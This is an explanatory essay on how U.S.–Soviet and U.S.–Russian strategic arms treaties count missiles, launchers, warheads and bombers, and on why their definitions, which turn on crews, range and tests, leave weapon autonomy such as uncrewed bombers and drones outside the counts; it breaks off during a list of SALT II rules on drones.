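# Why strategic arms treaties count launchers and warheads but not autonomy

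## What do strategic arms treaties count?

Strategic arms treaties capped the long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, could fire at each other. The series began in 1972 with SALT I, a product of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, and ended with New START, which expired in February 2026. The limits always applied to hardware: missiles, the silos and submarine tubes that fire them, bombers, and warheads. No treaty in the series has a category for autonomy, meaning how much a weapon does without human input. Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-armed torpedo, has made that gap easier to see.

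### Land-based missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers

New START limits "strategic offensive arms", a term it never defines, and instead lists the weapons it covers. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, prepared for the Senate, explains that "strategic" generally refers to intercontinental range, while "offensive" distinguishes these weapons from missile defences.

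The list has three classes of delivery vehicle, which is anything that carries a warhead to its target. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is launched from land. Its rocket burns for a few minutes, and the payload then coasts along an arc to the target. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) does the same from a tube in a submarine's hull. A heavy bomber is a long-range aircraft that carries nuclear bombs or missiles. A missile's launcher is the silo, submarine tube or mobile vehicle it is fired from.

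The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II, 1979) defined an ICBM as a land-based ballistic missile with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres, which was the shortest distance from the continental United States, measured at its northeastern border, to the northwestern border of the continental Soviet Union. It also counted every ballistic missile tube on a nuclear-powered submarine, whatever the missile's range, and every tube for a modern ballistic missile on any other submarine.

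The drafters found bombers harder to define. SALT II named the existing types, the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev. It also covered future types that could do the same job and any type equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. A cruise missile flies on wings for most of its route. If one flew farther than 600 kilometres in a test, every missile of its type counted as having a range above that limit. START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, replaced the list of names with a range figure. The treaty glossary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) defines a heavy bomber as one with a range above 8,000 kilometres or one equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles.

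Some thresholds are based on weight. START I classed an ICBM as "heavy" if it weighed more than 106,000 kilograms at launch or had a throw-weight above 4,350 kilograms. Throw-weight is the weight of everything the missile sends toward the target: the warheads in their protective shells, the mechanism that releases them, and any decoys.

### From silos to warheads

A treaty's unit of account is the object it counts toward its limit. Over four decades, this unit changed from the launcher to the warhead.

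SALT I counted launchers. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, by the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, the agreement held the United States to the 1,054 ICBM silos it already had and the Soviet Union to its 1,618. It also capped the United States at 710 submarine tubes and 44 modern missile submarines, and the Soviet Union at 950 and 62. Each side could add tubes up to its cap only by scrapping an older launcher for each new one. The agreement did not count bombers, as the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* points out, or warheads. Omitting warheads mattered because by 1972 the United States had begun to deploy multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads and send each to its own target. A silo counted the same whether its missile carried one warhead or three.

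SALT II still counted launchers but added bombers, under a combined ceiling of 2,400 that was to fall to 2,250 in 1981. Within that ceiling it set sub-limits on launchers for missiles with MIRVs, so it accounted for the number of warheads indirectly, as a property of the launcher. SALT II never entered into force.

START I limited each side to 6,000 warheads and 1,600 launchers and bombers. It counted warheads by attribution, which meant that the two governments agreed on a number of warheads for each type of missile, and every deployed missile of that type counted as carrying that number, even if it carried fewer. Fifty missiles of a type with an agreed load of ten counted as 500 warheads. Multiplying launchers by the agreed load gave only an upper bound on deployed warheads, but it didn't require anyone to look inside a missile.

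The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no shared unit of counting. It capped each side at 2,200 deployed warheads but let each side decide by its own method which warheads were deployed, so the two governments were not counting the same thing. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026) records that Russia did not count stored bomber weapons.

### The limits in New START

New START, whose formal title opens with the words *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, returned to common rules. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in April 2010, it entered into force in February 2011, and both countries had met its limits by February 2018. Each side could have no more than:

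- 700 deployed ICBMs, deployed SLBMs and deployed heavy bombers;
- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers;
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed and non-deployed together.

Within these totals each government chose its own mix.

Under New START, a missile was deployed if it sat in its launcher, and a launcher was deployed if it held a missile and was not used for testing, training or space launch. When a crew lifted a missile out of its silo for maintenance, both the missile and the silo became non-deployed. A bomber became non-deployed when it was at a repair or production facility. The ceiling of 800 included non-deployed launchers and bombers because a government could otherwise have kept hundreds of empty silos and spare bombers outside the count and loaded them quickly, a move that arms controllers call breakout. The treaty did not limit the number of spare missiles, but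 it confined them to listed facilities away from deployment sites.

For missiles, the parties to New START stopped using attributed warhead numbers and counted the reentry vehicles actually on each deployed missile. A reentry vehicle is the shell that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere, and each one counted as one warhead. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, this held even for a reentry vehicle with a conventional explosive inside, so a "warhead" under the treaty was not necessarily nuclear.

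Bombers still had an attributed number, with each deployed heavy bomber counting as one warhead however many weapons it could carry. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so counting the weapons on board would have given zero. The U.S. government also argued that bombers should count for less because they are slow and make poor first-strike weapons.

### A submarine beside a bomber

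An American Ohio-class submarine, for example, carries up to 20 Trident missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, another Washington research group, says each missile usually carries four or five warheads, or about 90 per submarine. A B-52 bomber can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, and a B-2 can carry 16 nuclear bombs.

| | Toward 700 | Toward 1,550 | Toward 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
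| Submarine with 20 missiles and 90 warheads | 20 | 90 | 20 |
| The same submarine in overhaul, tubes empty | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| B-52, able to carry 20 cruise missiles | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B-2, able to carry 16 bombs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Across the whole force, the counting rule greatly understates what bombers can carry. The same group lists 46 deployed B-52s and 20 deployed B-2s. Together they counted as 66 warheads, fewer than a single submarine, though they could carry 1,240 weapons at full load. The submarine fleet was not undercounted in this way. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* calculates that the 14 submarines counted as 280 launchers, at most 240 of them deployed, and that the 12 operational boats carried around 1,000 warheads.

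The choice between real and attributed loads matters just as much. A Trident missile can hold eight warheads. If New START had attributed eight to every Trident, the same submarine in the table would have counted as 160 warheads. The totals are therefore a poor measure of destructive power, but two governments that distrusted each other could both arrive at them, which was the purpose of the counting rules.

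### Objects, places and measurements

Everything included in these totals was an object, a place or a measured performance. The rules for when a weapon began to count show this most clearly. A new silo counted once its door was installed and closed, a submarine tube once its submarine first entered the water, a bomber once its airframe left the assembly building, and an ICBM once it left the factory. If a country stored missiles in pieces, each first stage counted as a whole missile. If it shipped them in sealed canisters, each canister counted as full from when it left the loading plant until the missile was launched or removed.

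Counting relied heavily on rules about location. Deployed ICBM launchers could be kept only at ICBM bases, deployed bombers only at air bases, and SLBM launchers only on ballistic missile submarines. A mobile missile launcher far from any declared base would have raised questions before anyone knew what was in it. Nuclear and non-nuclear heavy bombers could not share a base unless both governments agreed.

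The treaties measured performance by range, weight and the number of warheads a missile had carried in tests. SALT II's clause on future bombers came closest to requiring judgement, since it covered aircraft able to do a heavy bomber's job "in a manner similar or superior to" the existing types. To avoid relying on opinion, the drafters referred the criteria to a joint commission. They exempted an aircraft of a heavy bomber type from the count only if it had "functionally related observable differences", features that showed it could not do the job and that the other side could verify by remote sensing. SALT II's definition of a cruise missile includes the word "unmanned", but the word refers only to the absence of a crew.

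A weapon that belongs to none of the three classes is not counted. Under New START, a party that believed "a new kind of strategic offensive arm" was emerging could raise the matter in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's standing forum, but raising it did not itself limit the weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) reports that two senior American officials told the Senate in 2019 that Russia was developing new kinds of strategic arms that would not count toward the treaty's limits.

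### How each side checked the other

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) notes that the two sides verified compliance with SALT I by satellite, without on-site inspections, and that each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. New START repeated that promise. Both treaties call satellites and other remote sensors "national technical means", and both banned deliberate concealment that would defeat those sensors, though New START made exceptions for cover at ICBM bases and for shelters that protect weapons from the weather.

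Silos are large and do not move, so satellites can count them well enough. But satellites cannot count the warheads under a nose cone, and they can lose track of a missile on a truck. New START therefore required each side to declare its forces in detail and let the other side check the declarations. The governments kept a shared database of the numbers, types and locations of everything the treaty limited, and updated it with notifications sent between dedicated offices called Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Every missile and bomber also carried a unique identifier.

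The life of one Russian mobile missile shows how these tools worked together. Russia had to notify the United States 48 hours before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could watch, and again when the missile reached its destination. Once a crew had loaded the missile into a launcher, both counted as deployed and the database was updated. Russia also declared how many warheads the missile carried. From then on, American inspectors could visit the base at short notice, choose that missile from those present, and count its warheads.

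The treaty allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Ten of these, the Type One inspections, covered bases with deployed weapons. The host could drape the reentry vehicles to hide their design, but inspectors still had to be able to count them. If the host said an object on the front of the missile was a decoy or ballast, inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm it was not nuclear. The other eight, the Type Two inspections, took place at sites such as storage and repair facilities, where only non-deployed weapons should be.

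Inspections deterred cheating because the host could not predict which missile an inspector would choose. An inspector who found the declared load on one missile learned little about the hundreds of others, but a government that overloaded its missiles would have risked discovery at every visit.

New START also required each side to exhibit new types of weapon, so that the other could learn their distinguishing features. To be "distinguishable" under the treaty, nuclear and non-nuclear versions of the same bomber, for example, had to differ in ways that remote sensors or visiting inspectors could observe.

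The treaties also gave each side some access to the other's telemetry, the data a missile transmits about its own performance during a test flight. The negotiators asked to see little beyond what they had agreed to count, so the amount of telemetry shared differed between treaties. START I required the two sides to share most of it because that treaty sought to monitor missile development. New START did not restrict new types of ballistic missile, so it needed much less, and the parties exchanged data on up to five tests each a year as a gesture of openness.

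### Expiry without a successor

New START had a term of ten years and could be extended once by up to five, an extension the United States and Russia agreed in February 2021. Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending implementation. In September 2025 it proposed that both sides keep to the central limits for a year after the treaty ended. The United States did not take up the offer, and New START expired on 5 February 2026. Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, names Russia's war in Ukraine and American worry about China's nuclear build-up as key obstacles to prolonging the treaty.

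Nothing has replaced it. President Donald Trump wants a new agreement that includes China, which has less reason to accept limits because its arsenal is much smaller. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts it at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents announced a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement laid out no steps toward limits. Daryl Kimball, the association's director, wrote the following month in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that there were still no negotiations in any format. His proposal for the meantime would still count launchers and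 warheads. The five largest nuclear powers would freeze their long-range missiles and bombers and promise not to add warheads to them.

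## Why were launchers, range and payload chosen?

Scholars have attributed the choice to what satellites could see, which weapons seemed to make nuclear war more likely, and how much each government was willing to reveal to its rival. These explanations overlap, and the record partly supports each one.

### What satellites could see

The United States tried to limit strategic weapons before it trusted its satellites to count them. In 1964 it proposed that both sides freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels. The plan depended on inspectors, and the Soviet Union refused to admit them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) found that American officials also had private doubts, because inspectors looking for new reentry vehicles might have learned how American warheads and decoys worked.

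Eight years later, SALT I relied on satellites instead. Satellites could reliably photograph launchers but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators moved the limit from missiles to silos and submarines, as Coe and Vaynman report.

Range and weight are harder to see than a silo, but test flights reveal them. American commentary on the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II) explains that monitoring tests was important because some features of a weapon become apparent during testing. The treaty counted an ICBM as a new type if it differed from existing types in number of stages or kind of propellant, or by more than five percent in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. It also barred enlarging a silo by more than 32 percent of its original volume, which limited the size of missile the silo could hold.

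Better cameras may be only part of the explanation. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that Soviet rockets also changed. By 1962 American intelligence had found the main Soviet space-launch sites, but the space programme and the missile force shared boosters and launch facilities, so analysts struggled to tell them apart. The 1964 freeze also had a simpler problem, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge, because it would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers of weapons. By the early 1970s the Soviet military was putting its ICBMs in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known surface sites. Satellite monitoring worked because missile silos no longer resembled civilian launch pads. Better cameras would not help detect a property that has no outward sign.

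### Weapons that could make a first strike pay

Stability theory, rather than visibility, explains why governments worried about some weapons more than others. It holds that a crisis is most dangerous when one side could destroy most of the other's missiles by striking first, because both sides then have a reason to fire early. Whether such a strike could work depends on the number of missiles, their accuracy and how many warheads each one carries. If an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a missile in its silo, it must use two single-warhead missiles to destroy one, which leaves it worse off. A single missile carrying ten accurate warheads could destroy five.

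In the late 1970s many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was close to that position. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) quotes a prediction from the period that 210 of the 1,400 Soviet ICBMs would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of the American ICBM force. SALT II allowed at most ten warheads on an ICBM, so 210 missiles could carry 2,100 warheads, about two for each of the 1,054 American silos.

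Throw-weight became an issue because a missile that can lift more can carry more warheads. Edward Rowny, an American general who took part in the SALT II talks and then opposed the treaty, believed that greater throw-weight had also let Soviet engineers fit better guidance. He recalled that the number of Soviet warheads had seemed unimportant while American missiles were more accurate, but became very important once Soviet accuracy caught up.

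The danger was narrower than predicted. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* points out that American submarines and bombers could have destroyed more than 70 percent of Soviet economic value without the ICBMs.

Stability theory also implies a limit on missile accuracy, which did as much as anything to make silos vulnerable, yet no treaty in the series limited it. An outside observer can see where a test warhead lands but not where its owner aimed it. Limits on warhead numbers and throw-weight came only after SALT I, with rules that relied on test flights.

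Policymakers also had mixed motives. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that they have pursued disarmament, stability and advantage together, and uses the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, as its case. A cap on throw-weight would have served American ideas of stability while reducing a Soviet lead that Rowny put at three and a half to one. Similar arguments arose between the world wars. Coe and Vaynman note that when governments tried to single out offensive arms for limits, each described the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

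### How much monitoring a government will accept

Arms races cost both sides money, so rivals ought to gain by agreeing to limits and letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model to explain why they seldom do. It has two governments with a dispute to settle, one of which could build a new weapon and so win better terms. Each round of the model runs as follows:

1. The government that fears the weapon either takes costly action, such as an attack or an arms build-up, or offers a settlement.
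2. The other government decides whether to admit monitors, then accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If it accepts, it decides whether to invest secretly in the weapon, at a cost *k*. The investment succeeds with probability *λ*, and success becomes public at once.
4. If the investment fails, its rival detects the attempt with probability *τ*. Inspectors raise *τ* above what satellites and spies achieve alone.

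Without a deal, the second government invests, and its rival either tolerates this or fights. Both outcomes waste resources. A deal would save that waste, and the rival could hand over part of the saving as a reward for compliance. The deal holds only if the prospect of losing the reward outweighs the temptation to cheat:

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

*S* is the saving, *G* is how much better off a cheater would be with the weapon than under punishment, and *δ*, a number below 1, discounts payoffs that arrive a round later. The term in square brackets is the chance that cheating is discovered, either because the weapon works or because the rival catches a failed attempt. If one attempt in ten succeeds and satellites catch 30 percent of the failures, that chance is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 37 percent. Inspectors who caught 80 percent of the failures would raise it to 82 percent.

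This condition sets a minimum level of monitoring. The minimum is higher for weapons that a cheater could build quickly or that would greatly shift the balance of power. A cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden weapons matter less when each side already has a hundred.

If satellites and spies can provide the minimum monitoring a deal needs, the two governments can agree without inspections. Otherwise, the government under suspicion has to open its bases and factories. The rival's inspectors may then also learn things that would help it in a war, such as how well a base is defended. If they learn enough, the rival would do better to exploit the information than to keep the agreement, so there is also a maximum level of monitoring. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum lies below the maximum. If inspectors could learn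 only whether the other side was complying, the two governments could always find a deal, however tempting the weapon.

Arms control between the world wars fits this logic. The great powers limited large warships without inspections, because shipyards took years to build a battleship and could hardly hide one. They reached no agreement on air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch quickly to bombers, so checking a limit would have required inspectors. British officials feared that inspectors would discover how far Britain's military stocks had run down.

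The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how narrower inspections can save a deal. It eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, many of them on mobile launchers that satellites could lose track of. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to American plants. According to Coe and Vaynman, critics called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory.

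One Soviet plant posed a particular problem because it made both the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had identical first stages, so American engineers devised a scanner for the plant's exit that measured the second stage through the missile's canister. The scanner showed whether a banned missile was leaving and revealed little about the permitted one.

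The model assumes that both governments would like a deal if they could check it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that this willingness has to come first and appears to be missing today. Vaynman's later work adds domestic politics. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, a summary of her 2026 book, says that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make agreements possible. The monitoring problem therefore explains what governments put into a treaty better than when they sign one.

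### Weapons with civilian twins

Some technologies need far more monitoring than others. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference to two properties. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which depends on the technology's physical form, how engineers develop it, where armed forces deploy it and how fast an owner could convert a civilian version to military use. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, because an inspector who examines something common also learns about much else. They assessed 24 kinds of weapons and weapon platforms on both properties.

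| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: limits, at first without inspections | Warships, combat aircraft: limits, with no inspections or restricted ones |
| **Military version hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel production: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, modern drones, satellites since about 1970: almost no limits |

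Anti-satellite weapons show why the bottom right corner is so difficult. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on a ban failed in the late 1970s. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. Inspections might have provided that proof, but a 1984 report by the Reagan administration warned that they could expose other American military and civilian secrets.

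Vaynman and Volpe expect military artificial intelligence to fall into the same category. Inspectors would need to see a system's source code to determine its purpose, and that could reveal a great deal about other systems. They suggest that governments regulate what such systems do rather than who possesses them, although violations would then be discovered only after the damage was done.

That forecast does not fully apply to a nuclear torpedo. Their survey leaves out technologies that only improve a weapon, such as a vehicle's ability to steer itself. A nuclear torpedo also has no civilian counterpart. Inspectors would have to distinguish more and less autonomous versions of the same weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union had already faced a similar problem with MIRVs.

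### How SALT II counted MIRVs

A missile with MIRVs carries its warheads on a small manoeuvring stage, called a bus, which changes course between releases after the main rocket has burned out. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* classed reentry vehicles as independently targetable if devices on the bus or on the vehicles themselves steered them to separate aim points. This covered devices that used "electronic or other computers" together with engines or aerodynamic surfaces, and any other devices that might do the same job in future.

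A strategic arms treaty once mentioned onboard computers, but nobody had to inspect one because the counting rule depended on flight tests. If either side had tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, every missile of that type counted as having MIRVs, even if the type had also flown with a single warhead. This is a type rule, meaning that one demonstration of a capability settles the status of every item of the type.

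The Soviet SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 had all been tested with both single and multiple reentry vehicles, and the United States argued that nobody could determine how many a missile carried once it was in its silo (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Every missile of a type tested with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) was therefore counted as carrying them, a rule Americans summed up as "once MIRVed, all MIRVed". To keep test evidence available, both sides agreed not to encrypt telemetry when encryption would impede verification.

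A similar rule applied to launchers. If a launcher had held or fired a missile with MIRVs, every launcher of its type counted toward the MIRV limits, except those used for testing and training. This caused a problem at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two missile fields in what is now Ukraine, which had 180 launchers of the type built for the SS-19. Some held SS-19s, but others held the older SS-11, which had no MIRVs.

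In the mid-1970s, Fred Iklé told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* that Soviet negotiators insisted on treating two missile fields as a special case but would count all other launchers for the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19. The exception would have left the United States to work out which silos held which missile, which the counting rule was meant to avoid. The final treaty counted every ICBM launcher in both fields. Their 180 launchers took up more than a fifth of the 820 that the Soviet Union could have for ICBMs with MIRVs.

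To prevent another such dispute, SALT II required newly built or converted launchers for missiles with MIRVs to look different from other launchers on the outside. It also barred a bus from making more release manoeuvres in a test than the maximum number of warheads for that type of missile, whether or not it released anything. Otherwise, a country could have practised ten releases with only six warheads aboard and added the other four later. Manoeuvres to release decoys were exempt only if they differed from those for warheads.

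Some arms controllers believed that a verifiable ban on MIRVs had been possible only before the United States finished its flight tests and began deployment in about 1970. Potter (1977) called this a myth. SALT II lends Potter some support, since it limited MIRVs years after both sides had tested them. But under its type rule, a missile type that had been tested with MIRVs still counted as MIRVed even if its owner later put a single warhead on every missile of that type.

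### Bombers that had to look different

Flight tests were less useful for bombers, because the same airframe can serve as a bomber, a tanker or a submarine hunter. SALT II relied instead on "functionally related observable differences" that could exempt an aircraft from the count. These had to affect the aircraft's ability to do a bomber's job, so a new coat of paint would not have qualified. The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev bombers in use as tankers and promised to give them such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

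The drafters accepted a lower standard in some cases. They let any externally observable difference separate existing heavy bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles from those that did not. They exempted the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine aircraft closely related to the Tupolev-95 bomber, by name and only in its existing configuration.

START I adapted the method to differences that satellites might miss. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* explains that two versions of a bomber, cruise missile or mobile launcher always had to differ in function. If that difference was internal, the owner also had to add an external one that inspectors could see, even if satellites could not. The owner chose the features, and the other side could object in the treaty's joint commission if it found them unconvincing.

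SALT II provided no feature to distinguish one ICBM, the Soviet SS-16, from the shorter-range SS-20, which the treaty did not limit. The two missiles appeared to share components, and the United States expected to have great difficulty telling them apart once they were deployed, so the treaty banned the SS-16.

### What an autonomy rule would have to copy

It is hard to see how many warheads a missile carries or what an aircraft is for, but the negotiators found ways to regulate both through tests and visible features. A similar rule for autonomy would first have to name a particular function, such as choosing a target after launch, because "autonomy" alone is too vague for observers to check.

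The owner would then need to test the function before relying on it, and its rival would need to be able to watch the test. MIRVs met both conditions. Neither government would have relied on a bus that had never flown, and reentry vehicles heading for separate points showed what the bus could do. An underwater vehicle is harder to watch. Even if a rival tracked it through a whole test, a turn made by an onboard computer could look the same as one ordered by a distant operator or programmed before launch.

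A type rule would also need a stable link between the function and the hardware. A software change might give a vehicle new abilities after its tests were over, whereas adding a bus to a missile requires new hardware. The rule could instead count every vehicle with the sensors and computers needed for the function, whatever its current software. It could also exempt vehicles with a visible feature that prevents them from performing the function, as SALT II did with bombers. To check the software directly, inspectors would need more access than either government has so far agreed to give.

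Any rule of this kind would overcount. The Soviet Union had to use part of its MIRV allowance on silos that held missiles without MIRVs. Similarly, a government that had tested the forbidden function on one vehicle would have to count every vehicle of that type, including any that human operators controlled throughout.

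## Do the treaties ask whether anyone is on board?

The treaties distinguish between crewed and uncrewed weapons only among those that fly like aircraft. START I and New START classify a winged weapon as an aircraft if it has a crew and as a missile if it doesn't, if they classify it at all. They use the words "manned" and "unmanned", but neither word describes how much control a human has. A pilot on another continent can fly a drone from take-off to landing, and a bomber's crew can leave the flying to an autopilot for hours.

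### From "aircraft" to "heavy bomber"

New START builds its definition of a heavy bomber in four steps, which the U.S. government explained to the Senate in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*:

1. An aircraft is "any manned machine" that stays up through its interaction with the air. Machines that ride only on air pressed against the ground, such as hovercraft, do not qualify.
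2. An airplane is a powered, heavier-than-air aircraft with fixed wings.
3. A bomber is an airplane of a type with at least one member built or converted to carry bombs or air-to-surface missiles.
4. A heavy bomber is a bomber of a type with at least one member that has a range above 8,000 kilometres or the equipment for long-range nuclear cruise missiles.

Only the first definition mentions a crew, but the other three build on it, so a heavy bomber has to be manned. START I worked the same way, and its annex *Terms and Their Definitions* describes an aircraft in the same words. SALT II, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, called bombers "airplanes of types initially constructed to be equipped for bombs or missiles" and did not require them to have a crew.

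Both START treaties define a cruise missile as a missile that is an "unmanned, self-propelled weapon-delivery vehicle" and flies on aerodynamic lift for most of its route. According to the U.S. government's analyses of both treaties, this definition distinguishes cruise missiles from "remotely piloted airplanes". American officials therefore knew that airplanes could fly without a pilot aboard and did not regard such airplanes as cruise missiles.

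The negotiators of START I considered aircraft other than airplanes. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* mentions dirigibles, gliders, helicopters and craft that skim the sea on a cushion of air but can also climb above it. To stop either side from using such machines to get around the bomber limits, START I banned nuclear weapons on any aircraft other than an airplane if it could fly 8,000 kilometres or more. It also banned long-range nuclear cruise missiles on any aircraft other than an airplane, whatever its range. The treaty defined an aircraft as having a crew, so neither ban applied to uncrewed machines.

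The negotiators may not have applied the word "manned" so strictly. In a separate statement, they banned nuclear weapons on "lighter-than-air aircraft" and gave balloons, drifting aerostats and dirigibles as examples. A drifting aerostat is a free-floating balloon, and many carry no one.

### An uncrewed bomber with a range of 10,000 kilometres

Suppose a country had built a bomber without a cockpit while New START was in force, and it could carry nuclear bombs 10,000 kilometres and land at an air base. If it had a crew, each deployed bomber would have counted once toward each of the treaty's three limits. But because it had no crew, it would not have met the treaty's definition of an aircraft, so it could not have counted as an airplane, a bomber or a heavy bomber, whatever its range and payload.

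The aircraft is not clearly a cruise missile either. It is unmanned and self-propelled, flies on wings and delivers weapons, so whether it qualifies depends only on the word "missile", which New START does not define. The treaty's definition of a weapon-delivery vehicle doesn't help, because it relies on the same word, describing such a vehicle as "a missile of a type" that someone has launched, tested or deployed as a weapon. The American analysis does not count remotely piloted airplanes as cruise missiles.

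Calling the aircraft a cruise missile would have made little difference. New START did not count cruise missiles toward its limits. It classed planes equipped to carry long-range, nuclear-armed cruise missiles as heavy bombers, but this aircraft takes off from a runway and is not launched from another plane. The INF Treaty banned ground-launched cruise missiles, but only those with ranges of up to 5,500 kilometres. On a literal reading, a country could have built a hundred of these bombers without any of them counting toward its limits.

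Neither the American nor the Russian government appears to have taken a public position on this reading, and neither deployed such a bomber before the treaty expired. The analysis sent to the Senate gives the reading some support, since it applies the definitions just as literally to airships and helicopters. It concludes that these cannot be heavy bombers because they are aircraft but not airplanes.

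The same analysis also contains the best argument against the literal reading. According to it, the parties defined the weapons they limited "so as to capture any modernized replacements", and an uncrewed successor to the B-52 would be a modernised replacement by any ordinary standard. The phrase "remotely piloted airplanes" is also awkward, because an airplane has a crew by the treaty's own definition. Either the American officials used "airplane" loosely, or they thought an airplane could do without a crew, in which case the uncrewed bomber would have counted as a heavy bomber.

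A worried rival could have raised the aircraft in the treaty's consultative commission as a new kind of strategic offensive arm, but doing so would not have limited the aircraft. SALT II would have given the rival a stronger case, because its clause on future bombers did not mention a crew.

### The B-21

The question is less hypothetical because the U.S. Air Force wanted its new bomber, the B-21 Raider, to be able to fly with or without a crew.

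"Manned" has to describe how a machine was built to operate, not whether somebody is on board at a given moment, because New START counted bombers parked on an airfield with empty cockpits. On that reading, a B-21 with a cockpit is manned even when it flies without pilots.

A B-21 built without a cockpit would be harder to classify. Both the bomber and heavy bomber definitions contain a type rule, so if one B-21 has a range above 8,000 kilometres, every bomber of that type is a heavy bomber. But the rule covers only range and armament. It does not make the whole type manned if one aircraft has a crew, and a bomber still has to be an airplane.

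If a government cited that wording to exempt its cockpit-free B-21s, its rival would probably have the better argument. New START began counting a nuclear bomber before anyone had flown it, and the versions with and without cockpits would have looked nearly identical in satellite images. Exempting one version would also have defeated the purpose of counting bombers by type.

Arms control experts have paid more attention to how many B-21s will carry nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the Air Force wants at least 100 B-21s and that officials have said all of them will be nuclear-capable. Under New START, the United States planned to keep no more than 60 deployed heavy bombers. The Carnegie Endowment has proposed that a follow-on treaty exempt B-21s and Russia's planned PAK-DA bombers if their owner equips them only for non-nuclear operations and bases them apart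 from nuclear-capable bombers.

That proposal follows earlier practice. Scappatura and Tanter (2026) note in *After New START* that the United States converted 30 of its B-52s from nuclear to conventional use under New START. Those aircraft were no longer counted, although their cockpits and crews had not changed.

The Air Force did not expect New START to affect its next bomber. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *On the Outside* reports that Major General Johnny Weida told senators the treaty could last 15 years at most, so the new aircraft "will be outside that treaty". New START expired before the B-21 entered service.

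In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then led the command responsible for American bombers and land-based missiles, said that the Air Force planned to fly the B-21 with a crew and that he especially valued having one for nuclear missions. His preference was policy, and a later commander could change it without breaking any treaty.

### Unarmed drones in SALT II

In the late 1970s, the more pressing problem was a drone that looked like a cruise missile. Huisken (1980), in *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control*, explains that nobody could reliably determine a cruise missile's range or type of warhead from its exterior, its test flights or what carried it. The same airframe could also carry cameras instead of a warhead. If the version with cameras did not count as a cruise missile, a government could have built a large stock of them and armed them later.

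The Soviet Union raised the issue of unarmed pilotless aircraft in December 1978, when Secretary of State Cyrus Vance met Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister. Vance wrote in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* (1978) that the Soviet side seemed to want the treaty to cover unarmed versions of missiles that normally carried warheads, such as a reconnaissance version of the American Tomahawk. It did not propose to treat every unarmed pilotless aircraft as a cruise missile. The two ministers left the heads of their delegations, Ralph Earle and Viktor Karpov, to work out a type rule.

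The finished treaty had four rules on the subject:

- If either side had tested or deployed one winged, uncrewed vehicle to deliver weapons, every vehicle of that type counted as a weapon-delivery vehicle.
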